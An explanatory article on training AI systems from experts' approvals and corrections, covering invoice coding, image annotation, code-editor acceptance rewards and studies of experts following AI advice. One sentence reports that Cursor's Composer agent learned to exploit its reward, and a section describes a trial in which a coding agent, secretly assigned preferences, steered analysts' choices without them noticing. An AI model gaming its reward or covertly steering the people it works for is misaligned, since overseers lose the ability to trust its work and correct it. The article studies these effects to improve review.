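# Training AI on expert approval of its suggestions: over-reliance and how review quality is checked

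## What is expert verification of AI suggestions, and why train on it?

In expert verification of AI suggestions, an AI system proposes an answer to a case and a person who knows the field confirms, corrects or rejects it. The case may be an invoice that needs an account code, a photograph that needs a box around each bicycle, or webcam video from an online exam that may show cheating. Companies and research groups like this arrangement because it produces both a finished piece of work and a labelled example that can be used to train the next version of the system.

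A *suggestion* here is any result that an AI system gives a person to confirm, correct or reject. It becomes a *verified label* once a reviewer has confirmed it and the system stores it as if it were correct. A verified label can still be wrong, so checking its accuracy requires a *reference answer*, the best available independent answer to the same case.

### The review cycle

An early, clean version of the cycle comes from computer vision. In *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016) started with photographs they knew contained, say, a dog, but did not know where the dog was. Their program drew a box around its best guess, and an annotator pressed one key if the box fitted the dog well enough and another if it did not. The program retrained its dog detector on only the confirmed boxes and used the rejected ones to rule out locations. It then drew new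 boxes on the photographs that still had no confirmed box, and the cycle repeated.

Invoice coding follows the same steps. Every invoice that a business receives needs a general ledger code, which identifies the account the expense belongs to. The model reads the invoice and suggests a code, a clerk accepts it or types another, the system stores the outcome, and the model retrains on the stored outcomes. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026), whose author works with the invoice-coding company PredictAP, reports that PredictAP retrains its models on customers' corrections every day. According to Sage Intacct's *Best practices to train AI for smarter automation*, its accounting software learns only from bills that users post or submit for approval, not from drafts.

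Online exam proctoring works the same way. Software flags a glance off-screen or a second voice, a proctor upholds or dismisses the flag, and the vendor can train the flagging model on those rulings.

Reviewers' decisions can train a model to do the reviewing, as well as the model that makes the suggestions. Meta's SAM 3 outlines every object in an image that matches a short phrase such as "striped cat". To build its training data, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, had a model propose outlines, asked annotators to accept or reject them and then check whether any matching object had been missed, and sent the failures to people who fixed them by hand. The first phase produced 4.3 million pairs of image and phrase. The team then used the annotators' accept and reject answers to train a language model to make the same decisions, which roughly doubled the pace of the work.

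What the system keeps about each verdict varies a good deal. A bare code in a database looks the same whether an accountant worked it out or clicked past it. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), which describes a dataset for training robots to handle objects, has a fuller record: for each sample it keeps the source of the annotation, its review status, any reason for rejection and the history of corrections. Anyone who later wants to know how far to trust the labels needs that information, and it is hard to reconstruct afterwards. (How a stored verdict alters the model depends on the training method, which is a subject of its own.)

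### Why not have experts answer from scratch?

AI is trained on expert verification mostly because checking a suggestion is faster than annotating by hand. In a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, annotators took 1.6 seconds on average to give a yes-or-no verdict on a suggested box. Drawing a box by hand took 26 seconds by the usual method of the time, or 42 with quality control. Their whole training set took 5.8 hours of human work, against an estimated 33 to 53 hours for drawing. The resulting detector scored 45% on the standard accuracy measure, compared with 51% for one trained on hand-drawn boxes. Drawing boxes for the same 5.8 hours would have produced a detector that scored at most 33%.

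The advantage is less secure than it appears from those numbers. Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018), in *The Open Images Dataset V4*, used the same scheme on a much larger collection of photographs at Google. Checking one box took 3.5 seconds, but each accepted box took 8.5 seconds of annotators' time, because they also had to check the boxes they rejected. The team had also helped invent a faster way to draw boxes, in which the annotator clicks the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points. This took 7.4 seconds per box and was more accurate, so they switched to it, and about 90% of the boxes in the dataset are drawn. Whether verification saves time depends on how often the suggestions are right and how quickly the expert could answer unaided.

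AI appears to save accountants time. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, summarises a study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, in which accountants who used AI finalised monthly statements 7.5 days sooner than those who used traditional methods. Their records also became more detailed. But speed is poor evidence of the labels' quality, because review is also quick when everybody approves suggestions without checking them.

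Experts are scarce as well. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) starts from the observation that AI systems can now generate far more candidate solutions to research problems than specialists can read, so the candidates have to be filtered without throwing away the rare valid ones. In a business, the expert is usually on the payroll already and has to approve the invoice anyway, so the label comes "quasi for free", as Northeastern University puts it.

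### One click, three uses

Expert confirmations that come from ordinary work, with no extra labelling, tend to be used for more than one purpose. *Building AI at Moss* (van den Oetelaar, 2026) describes how Moss, a company that sells finance software, uses them both to train its system and to measure its accuracy. When an accountant confirms or exports a posting, this settles how the expense appears in the books and also serves as a training event. Moss calls such confirmations its "primary training signal". It uses confidence thresholds to decide which codes to apply without asking first, and it aims for at least 95% of these automatically applied codes to be right, judged against users' later confirmations and corrections.

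A single click by an expert can be a working decision, a training label and an entry in an accuracy record. I doubt the same level of care suits all three.

For the working decision, the right amount of care depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether somebody can undo it. A clerk is probably right to spend only two seconds checking the code on a small grocery receipt, because the accountant may catch an error at month's end, and little happens if nobody does.

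Training can tolerate some labeling errors, depending on the kind. In a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, 14.8% of the annotators' Yes answers were wrong, yet the resulting detectors performed about as well as those trained with simulated, error-free checking. The mistakes were mostly on borderline boxes that roughly covered the object. But if a clerk approves the same wrong code for the same supplier every month, a model can learn that mistake as a rule.

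The accuracy record needs the most care because it counts every wrong suggestion that reviewers miss as a success for the model. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a system that drafts farming advice in Ghana for agronomists to check. Its evaluation counts a draft as correct if the agronomist accepted it unchanged or edited it without changing the agronomic content. By that standard, 116 of 135 drafts (85.9%) were correct. This figure is a good measure of how much rewriting the experts did, but it measures the quality of the advice only if they would have noticed bad advice. Inattentive reviewers would have produced a higher figure.

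Dataset builders apply different standards to training and test data. In Open Images, untrained internet workers supplied about 20% of the verified image-level labels in the training portion and under 1% in the portions reserved for testing. Kuznetsova and colleagues also drew all the boxes in the test portions by hand, partly because they had found a faster drawing method by then. Carion and colleagues collected annotations from three experts for SAM 3's test data. An office that calculates its accuracy from daily approvals has no such separate test set.

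### A thousand invoices

Some arithmetic makes the problem easier to see. Suppose a model suggests codes for 1,000 invoices, each of which has one right code under the firm's rules. Three numbers describe what happens:

- *Model accuracy*, p, is the share of suggestions that are correct before anyone reviews them. Take p = 0.9.
- The *detection rate*, d, is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer catches. Take d = 0.5.
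- The *false rejection rate*, f, is the share of correct suggestions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Take f = 0.05.

The value of p is realistic. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026) trained small language models on 2,168 real invoices from seven clients of a British accountancy firm. The models whose last two layers they retrained got between 90% and 96% of the codes right. The values of d and f are assumptions for this example.

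| | Suggested code is correct | Suggested code is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer confirms | 855 | 50 | 905 |
| Reviewer rejects | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The layout and terms follow *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The 50 wrong codes that the reviewer confirmed are *undercorrections*, and the 45 correct codes that the reviewer rejected are *overcorrections*.

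The firm now has 905 verified labels, and 50 of them, or 5.5%, are wrong. That is an improvement on the raw suggestions, 10% of which were wrong, but a smaller one than the word "verified" implies. In general, the share of suggestions that the reviewer confirms, called the *acceptance rate*, is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d). The share of wrong labels among the confirmed ones is (1 − p)(1 − d) divided by the acceptance rate.

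The review may have helped even less, depending on what happens to the 95 rejected codes. Suppose the reviewer replaces each one and always gets the replacement right for the 50 codes that were wrong. The other 45 codes were correct, and each invoice has only one right code, so their replacements are wrong. With the 50 undercorrections, the full set of 1,000 contains 95 errors, compared with 100 without any review.

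The acceptance rate, 90.5%, is close to the model's true accuracy of 90% only by chance, because the 45 overcorrections nearly cancel the 50 undercorrections. A reviewer who rejected 9.5% of the suggestions at random, without opening any invoices, would produce the same acceptance rate, and one in ten of the confirmed labels would be wrong. A much more careful reviewer, with d = 0.9 and the same f, would confirm only 865 codes. This would make the model look worse, even though the confirmed labels would be far more accurate, with only 10 errors among them.

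### Facts and judgement calls

Two tendencies that come up constantly in the research might explain why a competent accountant would miss half of the wrong codes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking, even when there is evidence against it. A clerk who approves the code without opening the invoice shows automation bias. *Anchoring* is the pull that a first value or answer exerts on a later judgement. It can affect a clerk who does open the invoice. She would have chosen "office supplies" on her own, but after seeing "marketing" on the screen, she thinks the invoice fits that code. Experiments can test what causes these tendencies and how strong they are.

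Human review of AI suggestions is easiest to study when the correct answers are known. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each figure gave a company's emissions of one type in one year, and experts had already established the right number. Some errors were still hard for participants to find. They caught 82% of the errors where a number was garbled, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules.

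Northeastern University's *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) separates invoice fields that are usually printed on the document, such as the date and the vendor's name, from fields that the model has to infer from the customer's own practice, such as the ledger account. A reviewer can check the date by looking at the invoice, but the account depends on conventions that may never have been written down, and two clerks in the same office may code similar invoices differently.

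Some questions have a factual answer that isn't in the material the reviewer sees. Ceccherini and colleagues point out that an ordinary purchase and an entry in the director's loan account can come with identical invoices. They differ in whether the director or the business paid, and whether the purchase served the business. A reviewer who confirms the account code from the invoice alone is guessing, however carefully she reads it. Proctors often have the same problem, because the video may not show whether the candidate cheated.

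Data analysis is further from having a single right answer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) observes that a scientific question rarely determines a single analysis. Researchers must choose what to measure, whom to include and what to adjust for, and many combinations of these choices are defensible. The choices can change the result. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) builds on an exercise in which 73 teams analysed identical data and produced estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. *From More to Better* (2026) describes a more everyday case, in which two AI agents analyse the same business experiment over different populations or time windows. Both analyses may be correct but answer slightly different questions, so somebody has to decide which question the organisation wants answered.

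When an expert clicks "approve" on one of those analyses, the click records that she found the option acceptable, not that she would have picked it herself or that she thought about the alternatives. The numbers p, d and f also lose their plain meaning here, because they assume that each suggestion is either right or wrong. One way to restore that meaning is to fix a rule in advance (this firm books software subscriptions under this account) and score suggestions against it. Another is to accept several readings as valid, as Carion and colleagues did with ambiguous phrases in their test data. A database that stores only "confirmed" does neither, so a model trained on it gets the same signal from an endorsed preference as from a checked fact.

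## How does a click change the model?

A stored verdict changes a model only when a training program uses it. In *supervised training*, the program treats each confirmed suggestion as the right answer and adjusts the model to make that answer more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the program converts the verdict into a number, called a reward, and adjusts the model so that its suggestions earn more reward on average. Image-labelling projects such as Open Images use supervised training, while Cursor, a code editor, uses reinforcement learning.

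### Training on confirmed answers

Suppose an invoice model gives a 60% probability to "software", 30% to "office supplies" and the rest to other accounts, and the clerk confirms "software". The training program computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the confirmed answer. It then changes the model's parameters (its internal numbers) slightly to reduce the penalty. Afterwards the model gives "software" a bit more than 60% on this invoice, and usually on similar ones too. The calculation is the same if "software" was wrong, so a confirmation made without checking the invoice changes the model as much as a careful one, unless the program gives some labels less weight than others.

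The box-checking scheme of Papadopoulos and colleagues, which Open Images later adopted, shows how this works over many rounds. At the start, their program placed the box correctly in 43% of the training photographs. It also had other candidate boxes for each photograph. An annotator looked at the highest-scoring candidate and was supposed to answer yes if it overlapped the ideal box by at least half, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The program then retrained the detector on the confirmed boxes, using parts of the image that overlapped them by less than half as examples of background.

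The program also used rejections to narrow its list of candidates. A wrong box overlaps the true box by less than half, so any candidate that overlaps a rejected box by half or more can't be the true box. The program removed these candidates and then proposed the best one that remained.

Papadopoulos and colleagues simulated error-free annotators to measure how much this helped. When the program used verdicts only for retraining, it found the right box in 82% of the photographs, after about four checks per photograph. Also ruling out each rejected box raised this to 92%, and ruling out its close neighbours as well raised it to 95%. With real annotators, the program reached 83%. In a further run with a larger network and more photographs, detectors trained on verified boxes scored 58% on the standard accuracy measure, compared with 66% for those trained on hand-drawn boxes.

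Mistakes are hard to undo in this scheme. A wrong Yes removes the photograph from the queue, so nobody looks at it again. A wrong No removes the true location from the list, because the true box is among the rejected box's close neighbours. About 8.5% of the real annotators' No answers were wrong.

Kuznetsova and colleagues made the test stricter for Open Images. They asked annotators to accept a box only if it overlapped the ideal one by more than 70%, and gave the detector up to four attempts per object. Annotators accepted 48% of the first detector's proposals. After several rounds of retraining on accepted boxes, they accepted 70% of the last detector's proposals.

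A rising acceptance rate is a good sign only if the annotators keep to the same standard, and at first their standard was loose. In their first practice round they accepted 15% of boxes that barely touched the object. Each round had 360 boxes whose true overlap was known, and after every nine boxes the software showed annotators which answers were wrong and why. It ignored answers on borderline boxes (60% to 80% overlap), which let annotators concentrate on the clear cases. By the third round they accepted 98% of very good boxes and under 4% of poor ones (30% to 60% overlap), down from between 5% and 15%. Four in five annotators qualified after that round, and the rest needed one more.

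The boxes annotators approved were still less exact than drawn ones. When annotators redrew a sample without seeing the originals, the new boxes overlapped the verified ones by 77% on average, compared with 87% for two independent drawings of the same object. Yet detectors trained on the two versions performed almost identically, so slightly loose boxes seem to do little harm in training. The comparison doesn't cover the larger errors that the practice rounds were meant to prevent, such as a box around the wrong object.

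### Training a model to do the checking

In both projects, people judged every box. For SAM 3, Carion and colleagues trained models on people's earlier verdicts to take over part of the judging.

The team started from Llama 3.2, a Meta language model that can also read images, and turned each check into a multiple-choice question. The model received the photograph with the proposed outline drawn on it, the phrase the outline was supposed to match, and a short version of the annotators' guidelines. It then chose one of five ratings for the outline's quality. In a separate question with six options, it judged whether the accepted outlines covered every matching object. The annotator's choice served as the correct answer to both questions. The team first trained one model on over 200 million examples from both tasks, including outlines that people had added by hand, and then trained a specialist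 for each task on roughly 10 million high-quality human judgements.

To compare these AI verifiers with people, the team took cases that several annotators had judged, set one annotator's answer aside, and used the majority view of the others as the reference answer. They then scored both that annotator and the AI verifier against it. On outline quality, the AI verifiers agreed with the reference 77.7% of the time and people 75%. On completeness, the figures were 81.1% and 81.8%. So a verifier is about as good as one more annotator at predicting what most annotators would say. But if most annotators tend to miss the same kind of error, the reference answer will be wrong in the same way, and a verifier that has learned to miss that error will be scored as correct.

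The time savings came from an unexpected place. The team measured how long people spent on each pair of image and phrase in food and drink, a subject on which they had trained neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers:

| Way of working | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|
| A person outlines everything by hand | 90 |
| A person starts from suggested outlines | 86 |
| People check suggestions, then fix the failures | 50 |
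| AI verifiers check, people fix the failures | 23 |

Giving people suggestions to edit saved almost no time. Splitting the work into quick checks followed by repairs saved much more, and handing the checks to AI verifiers then more than doubled the pace. Most of that last gain came from phrases that matched nothing in the photograph, which made up 88.5% of the phrase-photograph pairs. Human time fell from 30 seconds to 6 for these pairs, and from 207 seconds to 152 for pairs with something to outline. In video, people took 40% longer to check and correct suggested outlines than to make outlines from scratch, although they also found 9% more objects.

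Carion and colleagues also tested whether checking suggestions improves the model. They trained SAM 3 on food and drink using its own unchecked suggestions, suggestions that AI verifiers had filtered, or suggestions that people had checked and corrected. Unchecked suggestions helped a little. Filtered ones helped far more, and with enough of them the model matched the one trained on human-corrected suggestions, provided the training mix also included good general data. For this task, at least, much of a verdict's value came from keeping bad suggestions out of the training set.

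Sahoo and Gkioxari (2026), in *Conversational Image Segmentation*, trained a model to outline the parts of an image that fit a request, such as "surfaces suitable for hot cookware". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the requests and accepted or rejected the outlines for all 106,000 new training examples, with no human involvement. The model also trained on existing datasets that people had annotated. People reviewed new examples only for the benchmark, the 1,687 examples that test the finished model, and accepted or rejected each one with a single click.

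### Acceptance as a reward

Code editors receive far more responses to suggestions than any labelling project. Cursor Tab, the autocomplete in the Cursor code editor, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trains the model directly on programmers' responses. Cursor released the resulting version in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

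The problem they wanted to solve was noise. Often nobody could tell from the code what the programmer will do next, and a bad suggestion is a distraction, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their solution with a simple reward:

- +0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

Let p be the chance that the programmer accepts. (In this section p is a chance of acceptance, which need not equal the chance that the suggestion is correct.) A suggestion earns 0.75 with probability p and −0.25 with probability 1 − p, so its expected reward is

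0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing nothing scores 0, so a suggestion is worth showing only if p, its chance of acceptance, is above 0.25. If 100 suggestions each have a 20% chance of acceptance, the 20 acceptances gain 15 points and the 80 rejections lose 20, so showing nothing would have scored higher. At 40%, 100 suggestions gain 30 points and lose 15.

A designer can set any threshold t by making the reward 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The threshold applies to each suggestion separately, so the average acceptance rate should end up above it. For comparison, *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that programmers accept about 30% of the completions that JetBrains' editors show them. That is much lower than in invoice coding, where a model may be right nine times in ten, but ignoring a suggested line of code takes a programmer very little effort.

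Why 25%? Jackson and colleagues use it only as an example, and their real reward is more complicated: it also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code. But there is a principled way to choose a threshold. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived one from programmers' time, using data from GitHub Copilot, a similar tool. Suppose reading a suggestion takes V seconds, waiting for it takes L, tidying it up after accepting takes E, and writing the code unaided takes W. If a rejected suggestion leaves the writing time unchanged, showing it saves p(W − E) − V − L seconds on average. That is positive when

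p > (V + L) / (W − E).

If reading takes 5 seconds, waiting 1, tidying 6 and writing 30 (invented numbers), the threshold is (5 + 1)/(30 − 6), or 25%. In practice, Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate these times well. Their best prediction of reading time was hardly better than always guessing the median. E includes the time spent repairing accepted code, but the simple reward for acceptance ignores it. That reward is 0.75 for any accepted suggestion, even one that takes an hour to debug.

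### How the reward reaches the model

One way to use acceptance data is to put a filter in front of the model without changing the model itself. Jackson and colleagues describe an earlier version of Copilot that apparently did this. A small statistical model scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot skipped any that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it used a *policy gradient* method.

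A "policy" here is the model's way of choosing what to do. In any situation, it gives a probability to each possible action, including showing nothing, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. After the programmer responds, the training program changes the model's parameters to make that action more likely in similar situations if the reward is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The size of the change depends on the reward, so for the same suggestion an acceptance changes the parameters three times as much as a rejection. A single change may be in the wrong direction, since a programmer can reject a good suggestion, but averaged over many responses, the changes go in the direction that raises the expected reward.

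If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and R is the reward, the program estimates the average of R × ∇ log π(a|s) and moves the parameters a small step in that direction. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which the action's probability rises fastest.

Supervised training on accepted suggestions is close to a special case of this. If the suggestions come from the current model, it amounts to a reward of 1 for each accepted suggestion and 0 for everything else, including making no suggestion. A suggestion then never scores worse than making none, so training gives the model no reason to withhold one. The penalty for a rejection provides that reason.

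The method needs fresh data after each update, because the average has to be taken over actions that the current model chose, and the existing records come from the previous one. Cursor therefore has to send the new version to users, collect their responses and train again. Each cycle takes an hour and a half to two hours.

Jackson and colleagues report that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore probably barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers mainly benefited from having fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore, and the figures don't show that the accepted code got any better. Cursor has since used a similar method for its coding agent, Composer, which learned to exploit its reward, according to daily.dev.

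RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of the method. The developers note that each request produces one suggestion and one verdict, so the program can't compare several answers to the same request the way many reinforcement learning methods do, which makes training noisier. Their small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but they didn't have enough real users, so another AI model supplied both the rewards and the test scores. The result supports the training procedure but doesn't show how well it works with people's clicks.

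GitHub uses acceptances differently for Copilot, whose model also predicts the next edit. According to *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*, the model learned first from recorded editing sessions and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a large reasoning model that grades each suggestion against written criteria. GitHub then tries the most promising versions on a small share of real requests and uses acceptances to help decide which to release. The November release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the version it replaced and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, much like Cursor's result. A careless acceptance can therefore help a worse version get released, but it doesn't directly train the model to repeat a particular mistake.

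### What a yes, a no and a correction are worth

A yes and a no take the same effort to give, but a yes can provide more information. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *One-bit Supervision for Image Classification*, studied this difference using photographs from 100 or 1,000 categories. If the model guesses "otter" and the answer is yes, it has the full label. If the answer is no, 99 or 999 categories remain. The same applies to an invoice model that chooses among 100 accounts. When an exam flag has only two possible rulings, cheating or not, a no also gives the full label.

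How much a model can learn from a verdict also depends on how predictable the verdict was. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Naming one of 100 equally likely accounts takes about 6.6 bits. If a model correctly gives its suggestion a 90% chance of being right, an honest yes carries only 0.15 bits. A no carries 3.3 bits but doesn't show which of the other accounts is right. The average is 0.47 bits per click, and it falls further as the model improves.

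Using a standard collection of photographs, Hu and colleagues compared 10,000 full labels with a mixture of 3,000 full labels and 47,000 yes-or-no verdicts, which add up to about the same number of bits. They took the verdicts from the known answers, so there were no reviewer errors. The mixture produced 28,300 correct labels, but a model trained on it without the rejections reached 69.4% accuracy, slightly below the 69.8% from the 10,000 full labels. Most of the confirmed guesses were for easy photographs that the model could already classify.

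The method used two copies of the model, a teacher and a student that learned to match the teacher's predictions on photographs without a full label. After a rejection, the program set the rejected category's score to zero in the teacher. Using the rejections this way raised accuracy to 73.8%, with similar gains on two other collections. GitHub similarly says that supervised training can show a model good code edits but can't explicitly teach it what makes an edit bad.

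A reviewer can also say why a suggestion is wrong. Papadopoulos and colleagues asked annotators to sort bad boxes into four types. If the box held only part of the dog, the program discarded every candidate that didn't contain that box. If it held the whole dog and a lot of background, the program kept only candidates inside it. If it missed the dog entirely, the program could discard every candidate that overlapped it. The fourth type covered boxes with part of the dog and some background. In simulation this was the best method, finding the right box in 96% of photographs after an average of 2.5 checks each. However, real annotators needed 2.4 seconds per answer instead of 1.6, and the whole job took 7.7 hours instead of 5.8 for an equally good detector.

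| Verdict | What the model can learn | Human time in the box studies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The suggestion is the answer, or close enough | 1.6 seconds |
| No | This answer is wrong, and perhaps its close neighbours are too | 1.6 seconds |
| No, with the type of error | Roughly where the right answer lies | 2.4 seconds |
| Full correction | The right answer, and that the suggestion was wrong | 7.4 to 26 seconds to draw a box |

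A correction is the most informative verdict, and in invoice coding it may take only a few seconds longer than a rejection, because the clerk has to enter a code anyway. An accounting system that keeps only the final code loses useful information, because the original suggestion and the final code together show which two accounts the model confuses.

A recorded verdict may not reflect what the programmer thought of the code. Code editors often record a rejection only because the programmer didn't accept the suggestion. Copilot's records count a suggestion as rejected when the programmer keeps typing, and RLinf's reproduction does so when the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The programmer may have judged the code to be wrong, or may have been reading documentation. Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to review their sessions and label what they had been doing when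 each suggestion appeared. A model predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time without those labels and 84% of the time with them. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tend to come from developers and projects with high past acceptance rates. Acceptances can also be ambiguous, because programmers often accept code and postpone checking it, as *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* notes in its review of earlier studies.

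### Suggestions that nobody sees

People can accept or reject only the suggestions they see. When Cursor Tab shows nothing, the reward is 0, whether or not the programmer would have wanted the hidden suggestion. Suppose the model makes poor suggestions in configuration files and learns from the rejections to stop making suggestions there. If later training makes it good at configuration files, there will be no acceptances to show the improvement. The policy's randomness helps somewhat, because the model still occasionally shows a suggestion, but as the probability of showing one approaches zero, so does the amount of feedback.

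The same gap makes it hard to check a filter. Mozannar and colleagues calculated that Copilot could hide a quarter of its suggestions and that programmers would have rejected 95% of the hidden ones. They could calculate this because Copilot had shown all of those suggestions and recorded the responses. Once such a filter is in use, programmers can't respond to the suggestions it hides, and the only way to repeat the calculation is to keep showing a random share of those suggestions.

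In Open Images, the gap shows up as missing labels. Kuznetsova and colleagues had image classifiers propose which objects each photograph might contain, and people confirmed or rejected each proposal. Two experts then searched 100 photographs for anything overlooked. The confirmed labels covered only 43% of the kinds of object present, or 59% excluding objects that were tiny or mostly hidden. Annotators couldn't confirm an object that no classifier had proposed. For the training photographs, the team did ask about proposals at every level of classifier confidence, so that annotators weren't judging only easy cases.

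Harder questions aren't always better, though. When Hu and colleagues asked only about the photographs on which the model was least confident, accuracy rose by about one percentage point on one collection but fell by three on a harder one. The model was weaker on the harder collection and guessed wrong so often that too few photographs received full labels.

Another solution is to ask people what's missing, as SAM 3's completeness check does. Exam proctoring needs a similar check, because proctors who judge only the moments the software flags can train it to raise fewer false alarms but give it no examples of the cheating it missed.

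## How often do experts approve what they should question?

An expert's approval is useful for training only if the expert would have rejected a bad suggestion. Researchers have tested whether data analysts, doctors and pathologists do this, often by controlling the advice so that they knew when it was wrong or one-sided. In some experiments the professionals missed most of the errors, while in others bad advice rarely misled them.

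### An agent with a hidden preference

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a trial about judgement calls, where there is no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume they do. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to work out what causes what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analysing data from an invented farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service that farms could choose to join. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either offering it to every farm or ending it.

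Along the way they faced four decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare the farms' productivity levels, with statistical adjustments, or how much productivity changed over time
- whether to estimate the effect for all member farms or only for those that enrolled
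- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more

For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

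On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% minus 14%). If nobody chose an option merely because the agent opposed it, the coin toss that set which option the agent favoured determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, analysts would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured.

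According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

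The agent's preference had a smaller and less certain effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favoured it, but a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if the agent's preference made no difference (p = 0.069). The four earlier coin flips may have mattered more. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted 82% of the recommendations from those flips alone, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, so a choice of measure or method could change the recommendation by moving the estimate across that threshold.

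Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. This is a problem for organisations that ask reviewers to write a reason for each approval, since a well-argued reason may have come from the same system as the suggestion. The analysts may still have been aware of the agent's influence, because they were asked to justify their choices, and a person can adopt someone else's argument because it is good.

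Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent every time made no mistake, and the 86% figure is not an error rate. The hidden instructions also made the agent argue harder than it normally would. But it has preferences even without them. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

Other features of the trial make it hard to generalise. It used one task with synthetic data, the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suspects that people are easier to steer on tasks that matter little to them, and describes the trial's task as fairly low-stakes and value-neutral. Working alongside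 an agent for an hour also gives it more chances to persuade than clicking "approve" on a finished result does.

The AI also improved the work in other ways. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A manager who checked the reports only for errors would see better work and have no reason to notice that the method had been chosen at random.

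### Advice with known errors

When a case has a reference answer, following bad advice is clearly a mistake. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources. Half the physicians had access to error-free recommendations, while for the other half the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

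Three physicians then graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which advice each participant had received. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with faulty advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

Those averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because both groups had sound advice on three of the cases. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group must have made the right diagnosis in about 62% of the three cases with faulty advice, since the average of 90.5 and 62 is about 76. On that assumption, a faulty recommendation made physicians miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have made roughly three times in ten. Some physicians resisted the faulty advice because they didn't look at it. NEJM Clinician's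 *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The trial had no group without AI, so it compares physicians who received bad advice with physicians who received good advice. Part of the gap between them comes from the help that good advice gave. Physicians working alone might have scored between the two groups or outside their range.

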